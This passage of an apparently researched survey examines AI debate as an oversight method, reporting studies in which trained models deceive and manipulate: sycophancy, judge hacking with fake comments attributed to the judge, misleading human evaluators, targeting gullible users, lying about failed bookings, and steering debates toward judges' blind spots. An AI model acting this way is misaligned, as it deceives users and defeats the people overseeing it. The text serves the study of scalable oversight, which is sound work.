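In the uniform panels, judges who held the correct minority view abandoned it more often than judges who held the wrong one, even though they had been more confident before the discussion. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when judges are alike, or that the false belief took hold more firmly. The difference may also be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant in three-judge panels. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels of seven was much clearer (*p* < 0.001).

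A tendency to follow the majority explains more of the switching than truth does. In uniform panels of three, judges whose answer was in the minority after the debate switched 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 93% to 82% in panels where most judges held the true belief, partly because a failure to agree counted as a wrong answer.

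Mixed panels did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. However, these panels combined different models, and each judge also had a different demographic persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. None of the debaters was trying to exploit a particular panel, so it also can't show whether real juries would protect debate from a skilled debater.

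### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

Rahman and colleagues let debaters see the judge's beliefs only when the judge was a model. They had GPT-4o imitate the people in their human study. Each persona included the person's age, income, religion and politics, and their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In one of two versions, the debaters received this persona and could adapt to it.

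The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing it did no visible harm. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the central worry about debate, and the result is encouraging. Because both debaters knew the persona, their tailoring may have cancelled out. There may also have been little tailoring to cancel, since GPT-4o hadn't been trained to persuade these judges and had tailored poorly in other experiments.

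The bigger doubt is whether the model judges resembled the people they were imitating. They were more accurate than both the real people, who scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona, which scored 69.8%. It's hard to see why imitating a sceptic would make a model better at COVID-19 facts. In debates, the model judges gave the same verdict as the real people 66% of the time. Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the personas captured very little of what caused particular people's mistakes. If a judge doesn't hold the belief in its profile, a debater gains nothing by appealing to that belief.

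An earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), looked at how debaters use information about the judge. It used moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers were consistent.

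The models then had to choose a side to defend, and were told about a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own answer. When a model put duty before retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. They rarely abandoned their original answer when they were given no description of the judge.

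Expecting an opponent did not reliably keep the models from switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate. If a system trained by debate chooses its opening answer to suit the judge, it may also choose answers to suit users who later ask it questions directly. The models may have switched because the prompt told them to convince the judge, rather than from a habit of flattery, but debate training gives a model the same goal.

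The researchers also had the models argue both sides. All four won more often when defending the view they had originally given. This might suggest that honesty is persuasive, and Carro and colleagues take it as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged these debates, and it was told to be objective. The debaters had chosen sides to please a vindictive judge who was described only in their prompts.

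Another possible explanation is that the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had opinions of its own. It picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, no matter who was arguing. Many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should lie about certifications, also had an answer that most chatbots would give. If the judge mostly shared their views, the debaters would win more often when arguing for those views, even if they argued both sides equally well. The study didn't measure the judge's opinions in advance, so we can't tell whether the debaters were more persuasive when arguing for their own views or the judge already agreed with them.

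The ratings of argument quality fit this second explanation fairly well. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though that side lost more often. The researchers suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it does when people lie, but they're unsure whether this applies to models. Perhaps the models just had to work harder to argue the less obvious side.

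### The reasons an AI judge likes

An AI judge can have political leanings even when nobody assigns it any. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* tested this on four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered a political question, and then a simulated user argued with it for five turns. The researchers varied the user's politics, apparent expertise and style, and had users of every political orientation argue both sides. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach.

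By the last turn, the models accepted 68% of arguments for progressive positions and 27% of those for conservative ones. The user's politics also affected acceptance of arguments for the same position. The models accepted 37% of arguments for conservative positions from left-wing users, but only 11% from users on the radical right. For progressive positions, the figures were 80% and 46%. Apparent expertise made a smaller difference, and style made less still.

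This is effectively a test of tailoring, since the conclusion stays fixed while the reasons change to suit different outlooks. The difference is much larger than those found in most experiments on people. Left-wing users were also better at getting models to change sides, as distinct from accepting an argument. After adjusting for other factors, models that started on the opposite side were 9.4 percentage points more likely to switch to a left-wing user's side than to a right-wing user's. The arguments may have differed in quality as well as politics, though the researchers checked samples of them for this.

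The bias remained when the models saw both sides of a debate. The researchers also had them judge 5,376 real debates from debate.org, the forum that El Baff's team had used. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of their debates and radical-right participants in 25%. The original human voters' preferences varied much less with the participants' politics. The models' favourite was the human winner only 57% of the time, so persuading an AI judge seems to take quite different skills from persuading people.

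The models' leanings also depended on their training data. The researchers trained copies of one Qwen model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI. The Wikipedia version was 13.1 points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users, while the Grokipedia version favored right-wing users by 1.2 points. A larger Qwen model shifted in the same direction. Two developers who used the same debate procedure with different judges could therefore reward their debaters for different politics.

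These results show that an AI judge can respond to the ideology behind an argument, and that debaters could learn from its verdicts which ideology it favors. They don't measure accuracy, because the questions were about political opinions and had no agreed answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured whether human judges reached the right answer when debaters knew what the judges believed. In the human debates where accuracy was scored, the debaters knew nothing about the judge's views. Rahman and colleagues gave debaters the judge's profile only when the judge was a model, and left the human version to future work. The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues had neither human judges nor right answers.

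An experiment to fill this gap would need factual questions with known answers that people on one political side tend to get wrong. Half of the questions should have answers that liberals find unwelcome, and half should have answers that conservatives do. Each judge would then meet some truths that suit their outlook and some that don't. The judges would state their politics and explain their first answer in writing. The researchers would then randomly assign each judge to one of these versions:

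| Who sees the judge's profile | What the version would show |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | How well debate works without tailoring |
| Both debaters | Whether their tailoring cancels out |
| Both debaters, but the profile is someone else's | Whether any effect comes from the fit with this judge |
| Only the debater with the wrong answer | How much damage one-sided tailoring can do |
| A consultant with no opponent | How much protection the opponent provides |

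The results would have to report accuracy separately for truths that suit the judge's outlook and truths that don't. Suppose that when neither debater has seen the judge's profile, judges are right 80% of the time when the truth suits their outlook and 60% when it doesn't. If both debaters then see the profile, accuracy might rise to 88% in the first case and fall to 52% in the second. The judges would have become more dependent on what they already believed, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it had an assigned belief. But average accuracy would stay at 70%, so tailoring would look harmless if only the average were reported.

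This experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. To detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% with 80% power, researchers would need about 1,370 verdicts in each version, and more if each person judged several debates. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 350 in each version. The main debate experiment of Carro and colleagues had 92 verdicts.

The debaters would also need a chance to learn what persuades the judge, since a null result with untrained models would be weak evidence about trained ones. At a minimum, the researchers could use best-of-*N* selection, with a selecting model trained on the reactions of real people whose views are similar to the judge's. The opponent should have the same help, and should be free to tell the judge when the other side is tailoring its arguments to the judge's politics.

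## What do models learn when they are rewarded for convincing a judge?

A model rewarded for convincing a judge learns to do whatever raises the score the judge gives it, which often includes making wrong answers more convincing. Training the model against an opponent has reduced this problem in experiments on reading and mathematics. But the opponent can also learn to mislead the judge, and none of these experiments used judges with political loyalties.

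### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. When the reward is a judge's approval, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a question. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ.
2. A judge scores each answer. The judge is usually a reward model that predicts people's scores, or a language model with instructions to act as judge.
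3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The cycle repeats over thousands of questions.

Suppose the juror in the courtroom example scores a model's answers about the well. One draft happens to mention that the agency that took the samples needs to justify its budget. The juror distrusts government, so she gives this draft a slightly higher score, and training makes such remarks slightly more likely. After enough rounds, the model makes them regularly, even though nobody asked it to tailor its answers and nothing in the training program refers to the juror's politics.

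A little arithmetic shows how the truth can lose out. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the model earns 1 for each accepted answer, then

average reward = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.60. The average would rise to 0.80 if the model learned to answer every question correctly. It would also rise to 0.80 if the model answered no more questions correctly but the judge came to accept 80% of its wrong answers too. Earning more reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking, and doing so by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking.

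### Agreeing with the user

The best-known result of training on approval is sycophancy, where a model fits its answers to the user's stated views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. They were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

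The researchers then examined the human ratings that developers use for training. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias in any one rating was small, but training applies it many thousands of times.

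Human ratings may not be the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggested answer, and measured

gap = log *p*(model's own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

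push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Counting changed answers therefore mixes up how strongly a suggestion influences the model with how sure the model was to begin with. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The tendency to back down in conversation mostly appeared after further training. Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every version with further training dropped them more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often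 as loosely held ones.

This matters for AI judges as well as debaters. A judge model with this habit might give in to any debater who contradicts it, although that debater's opponent is there to argue back.

### Convincing without being right

Training a model on approval can also help it convince people who have expressed no opinion that its wrong answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They used ordinary training methods and did not encourage deception.

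Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then checked the models' output from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the text, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
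|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of arguments about similar texts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | General ratings of chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators don't seem to have become careless, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

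The reading model learned to invent or select evidence more convincingly, and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few simple tests people tended to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, they became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was caused by the reward rather than by reinforcement learning itself. The damage might have been smaller with more time or stronger evaluators.

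### Finding the users who can be influenced

Those models had no information about the individual people who would check their work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied models rated by the same people who talk to them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

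In political conversations, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. In another setting, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

In the experiment most relevant to tailoring, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rewarded the model for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short description, and the descriptions of the first group suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it must have picked up other cues.

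Here models learned tailoring from ratings alone, and it was hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. In the booking task, filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of making them. The researchers built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so we can't tell from the experiment how common such users are in reality.

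Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit as individuals. The model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score it, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. But a rater who talks with the model gives it information about themselves, and so does a debate judge who starts by writing down an opinion, as in the protocol of Michael and colleagues.

### Winning over a crowd

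Training a model to appeal to an audience as a whole can still reward dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds. Each simulated person commented on two messages and chose one, and training reinforced the message that the majority chose. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

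With this version, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained selves. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm:

| Share of messages flagged for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
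| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to be truthful. Most of the rises were small. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger. It also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

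The gains in appeal carried over to people, at least for sales. El and Zou showed people pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and people preferred the trained version's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

Preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive, though. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published in October 2026, measured how the attitudes of 835 Americans changed when they each read texts on ten political questions. The researchers started with a small Llama model and trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed readers' attitudes more.

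The average change in attitude was 0.103 after the conspiracy stage, 0.178 after the imitation stage and 0.185 after the preference stage, compared with 0.056 for a neutral text. The gain from imitation was clear (a standardised effect of 0.30), but the preference stage had no detectable further effect (0.03). This is the reverse of the 707-issue study, where imitation had no detectable effect and a reward model helped.

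One likely reason is that the preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the model had already learned to imitate. The model also never received a score for its own writing, which it would in the cycle described above. The size of these effects is uncertain. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, which is surprising because it often changed attitudes in larger experiments. All the AI texts were personalised, so the study can't show whether training made the tailoring itself more effective.

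### Adding an opponent

If an opposing critic earns whatever reward the first model loses, the critic is rewarded for reducing *f*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It is also rewarded for reducing *t*, the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Whether debate training helps depends on which of these the critic learns more easily.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this on stories that the judge couldn't see. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for opposite answers. Training went as follows:

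1. At each turn, one side wrote two alternative speeches.
2. The debate continued from each of them to the end.
3. Each speech received a score based on how confident the judge finally was in that side's answer.
4. Training made the better-scoring speech more likely.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version sided with a consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had learned to persuade it.

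The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% during training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained a consultant instead, it convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The researchers also tested successive versions of both models with a GPT-4o judge that was not used in training. Its rankings of the debater versions had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's, compared with 0.51 for the consultant versions. This suggests that the consultant learned to exploit the quirks of the training judge, while the debater learned to argue in ways that convinced both judges.

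This is good news for debate, but rebuttals had little to do with it. The researchers compared several ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and combined | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from having a case for each answer. Debates with one round, in which neither side could reply, were as useful to the judge as debates with two rounds. An opponent can only expose tailoring by replying to it, so this experiment gives little evidence that exposing it works.

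### What happens to the judge during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of debate training so far, and shares some authors with the 2024 comparison on nine sets of questions. The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics. A smaller Gemini model, which was not trained further, judged its solutions. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

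In the one-sided version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the judge also saw a critique written by a second copy of the model. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes each received. If the judge accepted the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained fake comments attributed to another participant, such as the judge. The judge also checked less carefully, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

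With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between one-sided training and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

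Slower learning may explain some of this stability, though it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so judge hacking may have had less time to develop.

The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critique, which led to faster hacking than the ordinary one-sided version. The reading experiment had found that judges benefited from seeing two cases side by side, but it didn't involve training models this way.

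### The critic can hack the judge too

Debate training worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long text. In the terms used earlier, the critic had driven down *t* as well as *f*. The successful experiments allowed critiques of 50 to 150 words. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

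Instructions to be honest lost their effect during training. The critic's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it got no reward for doing so. Some of its criticisms identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

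To test debate with a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than fifty words. The judge's reliability then fell fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

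In the debates with the weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often misquoting the solution, and the solver responded with accusations and emphatic formatting. Accuracy improved anyway, which suggests that debate can help without making the debaters honest. But these debates only weakly support the hope that debaters will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Knowing the truth also didn't make a critic good at conveying it. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train critics. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy.

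### What sets the pace of judge hacking

The results with a weakened judge leave open whether hacking speeds up because the judge is poor or because the model is so much better than the judge. Developers need to know which, since a poor judge can be replaced, but a growing gap would affect any judge that didn't keep up with the models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. In 12 pairings of model and judge, the judge answered yes or no without seeing the correct answer. These are some results for the smaller model on test problems:

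| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

None of the 12 pairings produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of convincing ones, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model still showed no detectable gain. Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic error.

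To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculated

fooled fraction = (*f* − *f*₀) ÷ (1 − *f*₀)

where *f*₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training. The fraction is 0 if training hasn't made the judge any worse and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. It levelled off at 0.37 for the 7-billion Qwen judge and at 0.98 for the 1.5-billion one. Over all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start ended up less fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). Size alone didn't determine this, since the fraction reached 0.67 for the 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion OLMo one.

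The evidence on speed is less clear. If the gap between judge and model determined how quickly the judge was fooled, a judge far ahead of the model should take longer to fool than one only slightly ahead. The opposite happened in two planned comparisons. In the first, the judge with the larger lead was half fooled after about 26 training steps, and the one with the smaller lead after about 90. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Also, in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight concerns judges weaker than the models they supervise. The results give developers a reason to improve their judges, but don't establish that a good judge would withstand a much more capable model.

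### Questions without an answer key

The clearest evidence of judge hacking comes from reading, programming and mathematics because researchers can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues expect subjective questions to be harder because, without an objective answer, a judge may have much more difficulty telling sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

Training would also make the political leanings of AI judges matter more. Some untrained models already choose the side they expect the judge to prefer, and training would give them feedback on those guesses.

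## What does the theory of debate assume about its judge?

The theory of debate assumes that a human judge answers small, simple questions correctly or makes only random mistakes. Theorists have proved that, with such a judge, debate can settle questions far too large for the judge to work through alone. The proofs don't cover a judge who leans the same way whenever a question touches on politics, and debaters have a lot of control over which questions the judge must answer.

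### One receipt out of a million

Suppose Alice says that a company's million receipts add up to £80 million, and Bob says they don't. The judge has no time to add up a million numbers, so Alice gives a total for each half of the pile. If her overall figure is wrong, either the two totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see at once, or at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a half whose total he disputes, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds only one receipt remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge compares that receipt with Alice's figure for it and sees who was right.

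Theorists call this recursive decomposition. The debaters split a large question into smaller ones, find one they disagree on, and split that one, until they reach something the judge can settle directly. If the overall total is false, there must be a false total at every level below it, so an honest Bob can trace the error to a single receipt. If Alice is honest, Bob will lose when the judge checks the receipt, whichever half he disputes.

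In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed how far this idea can go in principle for a judge whose time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. If one adviser hands over a proof, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found, like a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

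A typical PSPACE problem is whether White can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply by Black. In a debate, Alice plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether White can force a win.

### Debaters with limited time

Even though Alice is telling the truth, she might have to examine more continuations than any computer could handle to be sure of the best move. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2023, avoids this problem by covering a narrower range of questions. An honest debater's work grows only polynomially, and the judge checks a small part of it.

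The protocol treats the task as a long series of steps that somebody could carry out from written instructions. Some of the steps ask for a human judgment. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so each step has a probability of coming out as "yes". Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the procedure, which in outline is as follows:

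1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The debaters draw a random number that neither of them controls, and use it to turn this probability into a "yes" or a "no".
3. Bob either accepts Alice's probability or stops the debate to dispute it.
4. If Bob disputes it, the judge collects many fresh answers to that one question and works out how often they are "yes". Alice loses if her probability is too far from this share, and otherwise she wins.
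5. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

The protocol deals with human error by asking the disputed question again. The number of fresh answers it needs depends on a constant, *K*, which measures how sensitive the task is to small errors. If the probability at every human step shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *Kδ*. With *K* = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers, enough to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. With *K* = 10, it requires a hundred times as many. Theorists choose such constants to make a proof work, and nobody would run a debate this way.

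### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can trace a false total down through the receipts because he can add up each half and see which one is wrong. He may have no such test for an ordinary argument. AISI recalls that in early human experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments whose flaws were hard to find. To deal with the ambiguity, the experimenters proposed cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy can't adjust its answers to fit what the opponent said later.

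The hidden flaws were harder to deal with. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with a hundred plausible subclaims. Bob knows the claim is false, so at least one subclaim must be false, but he can't tell which. If he has to pick one to dispute, he will probably pick a true one and lose. Theorists call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because he can say that each of the hundred subclaims is 99% likely to be true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only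 37%.

Under quite demanding conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. Irving lists "stability, compactness, and A-provability" in an online comment on what debate requires. Stability means that small changes to the inputs don't drastically change the results. A-provability means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* likewise covers problems where the AI system could solve any subproblem if asked. This leaves out cases where a system reaches the right answer by something like intuition and can't justify the steps. AISI lists a trial of the protocol with human participants as work still to be done.

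*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) presents a protocol in which an honest Alice can win if she finds a way of splitting the problem that has a low "fractional block sensitivity", *ρ*. This measures how easily wrong answers to the small questions could overturn the answer to the large one. Suppose a hundred water samples from the well in the courtroom example are all clean. If one contaminated sample is enough to prove pollution, a single wrong reading reverses the conclusion, and *ρ* is 100. If most samples must be contaminated, reversing it takes 51 wrong readings, and *ρ* is only about 2.

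When Alice's answer to the whole problem is wrong, the protocol catches her with probability *ρ*⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With one level, that is 1% under the single-sample rule and about 50% under the majority rule. Even with *ρ* = 2, the probability falls to roughly one in a thousand at ten levels, so a developer would have to run a great many debates to catch the error reliably. In this protocol, too, a human settles the lowest level.

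### The human as an oracle

In these proofs, the human judge is an "oracle", a device that takes a question and returns an answer. The theory doesn't explain how the oracle reaches its answers. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the answers can vary, but each is assumed to be independent of the others, even when two people get the same question. This is a strong assumption about human error.

The proofs also define the correct answer to the large question as whatever somebody would get by following the instructions in full and consulting the oracle at every step that calls for it. So the theorem shows that a short debate reaches the conclusion human judgment would reach if people had the time to apply it everywhere, but not that this conclusion is true. A juror who is certain that government laboratories invent their results would still throw out the samples after reading every file on the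 well, and an ideal debate would reach the same conclusion with much less reading.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the ideal judge in more detail. Its unbiased judge starts from probabilities that match the real world, updates them correctly on each piece of evidence the debaters reveal, and gives the answer they imply. A biased judge may start from the wrong probabilities. The paper treats this kind of predictable imperfection separately from manipulation, where a debater finds a "bug" in the human judge or uses bribes or threats. Political loyalty doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a predictable imperfection that a debater could also learn to exploit.

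### Noise and bias

Asking again averages out random errors but not a bias that most people share. Suppose a judge collects several independent answers to a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority:

| Chance that each answer is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 51 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 25% | 7% |

When individual answers are right 40% of the time, asking more people makes the judge more likely to be wrong. The 20 million answers in the doubly-efficient protocol would measure a shared bias extremely accurately, and the protocol would then check Alice's claim against that measurement.

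Random errors by the judge can also help the losing debater. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that a losing Go player may complicate the position on purpose, since more randomness gives the weaker side a better chance. A losing debater has the same incentive to make the exchange hard to follow. More answers or more debates reduce this advantage.

A shared bias can do serious damage even if it affects very few questions. Suppose people read receipts correctly 99% of the time but nearly always mistake a certain handwritten 7 for a 1. This would hardly matter if the judge checked a receipt at random. But Alice chooses how to make her false total add up, and she can put the whole discrepancy into receipts with that kind of 7. Bob correctly traces the error to one of them, but the judge reads the 7 as a 1 and decides for Alice. Bob's honesty and skill don't help, because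 they lead the judge to a question the judge gets wrong.

In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues that debate in general is open to exploitation if the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's "cognitive blind spots". Training could reward such steering, as it rewarded judge hacking in the experiments on mathematics. Recursive debate may even make steering easier, because every split gives a dishonest debater another choice about where to put the false part.

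Splitting a question into smaller ones probably reduces a judge's bias in many cases, which is a good reason to do it. The juror's politics shouldn't affect how she answers "Does page 212 record solvent in sample 14?" But the plant's advocate may concede page 212 and dispute whether the laboratory is honest, and that question is still political however small it is. Concrete evidence doesn't necessarily protect a judge either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges seemed more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but debaters could exploit their biases whatever they based their reasoning on.

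### A small model of tailoring

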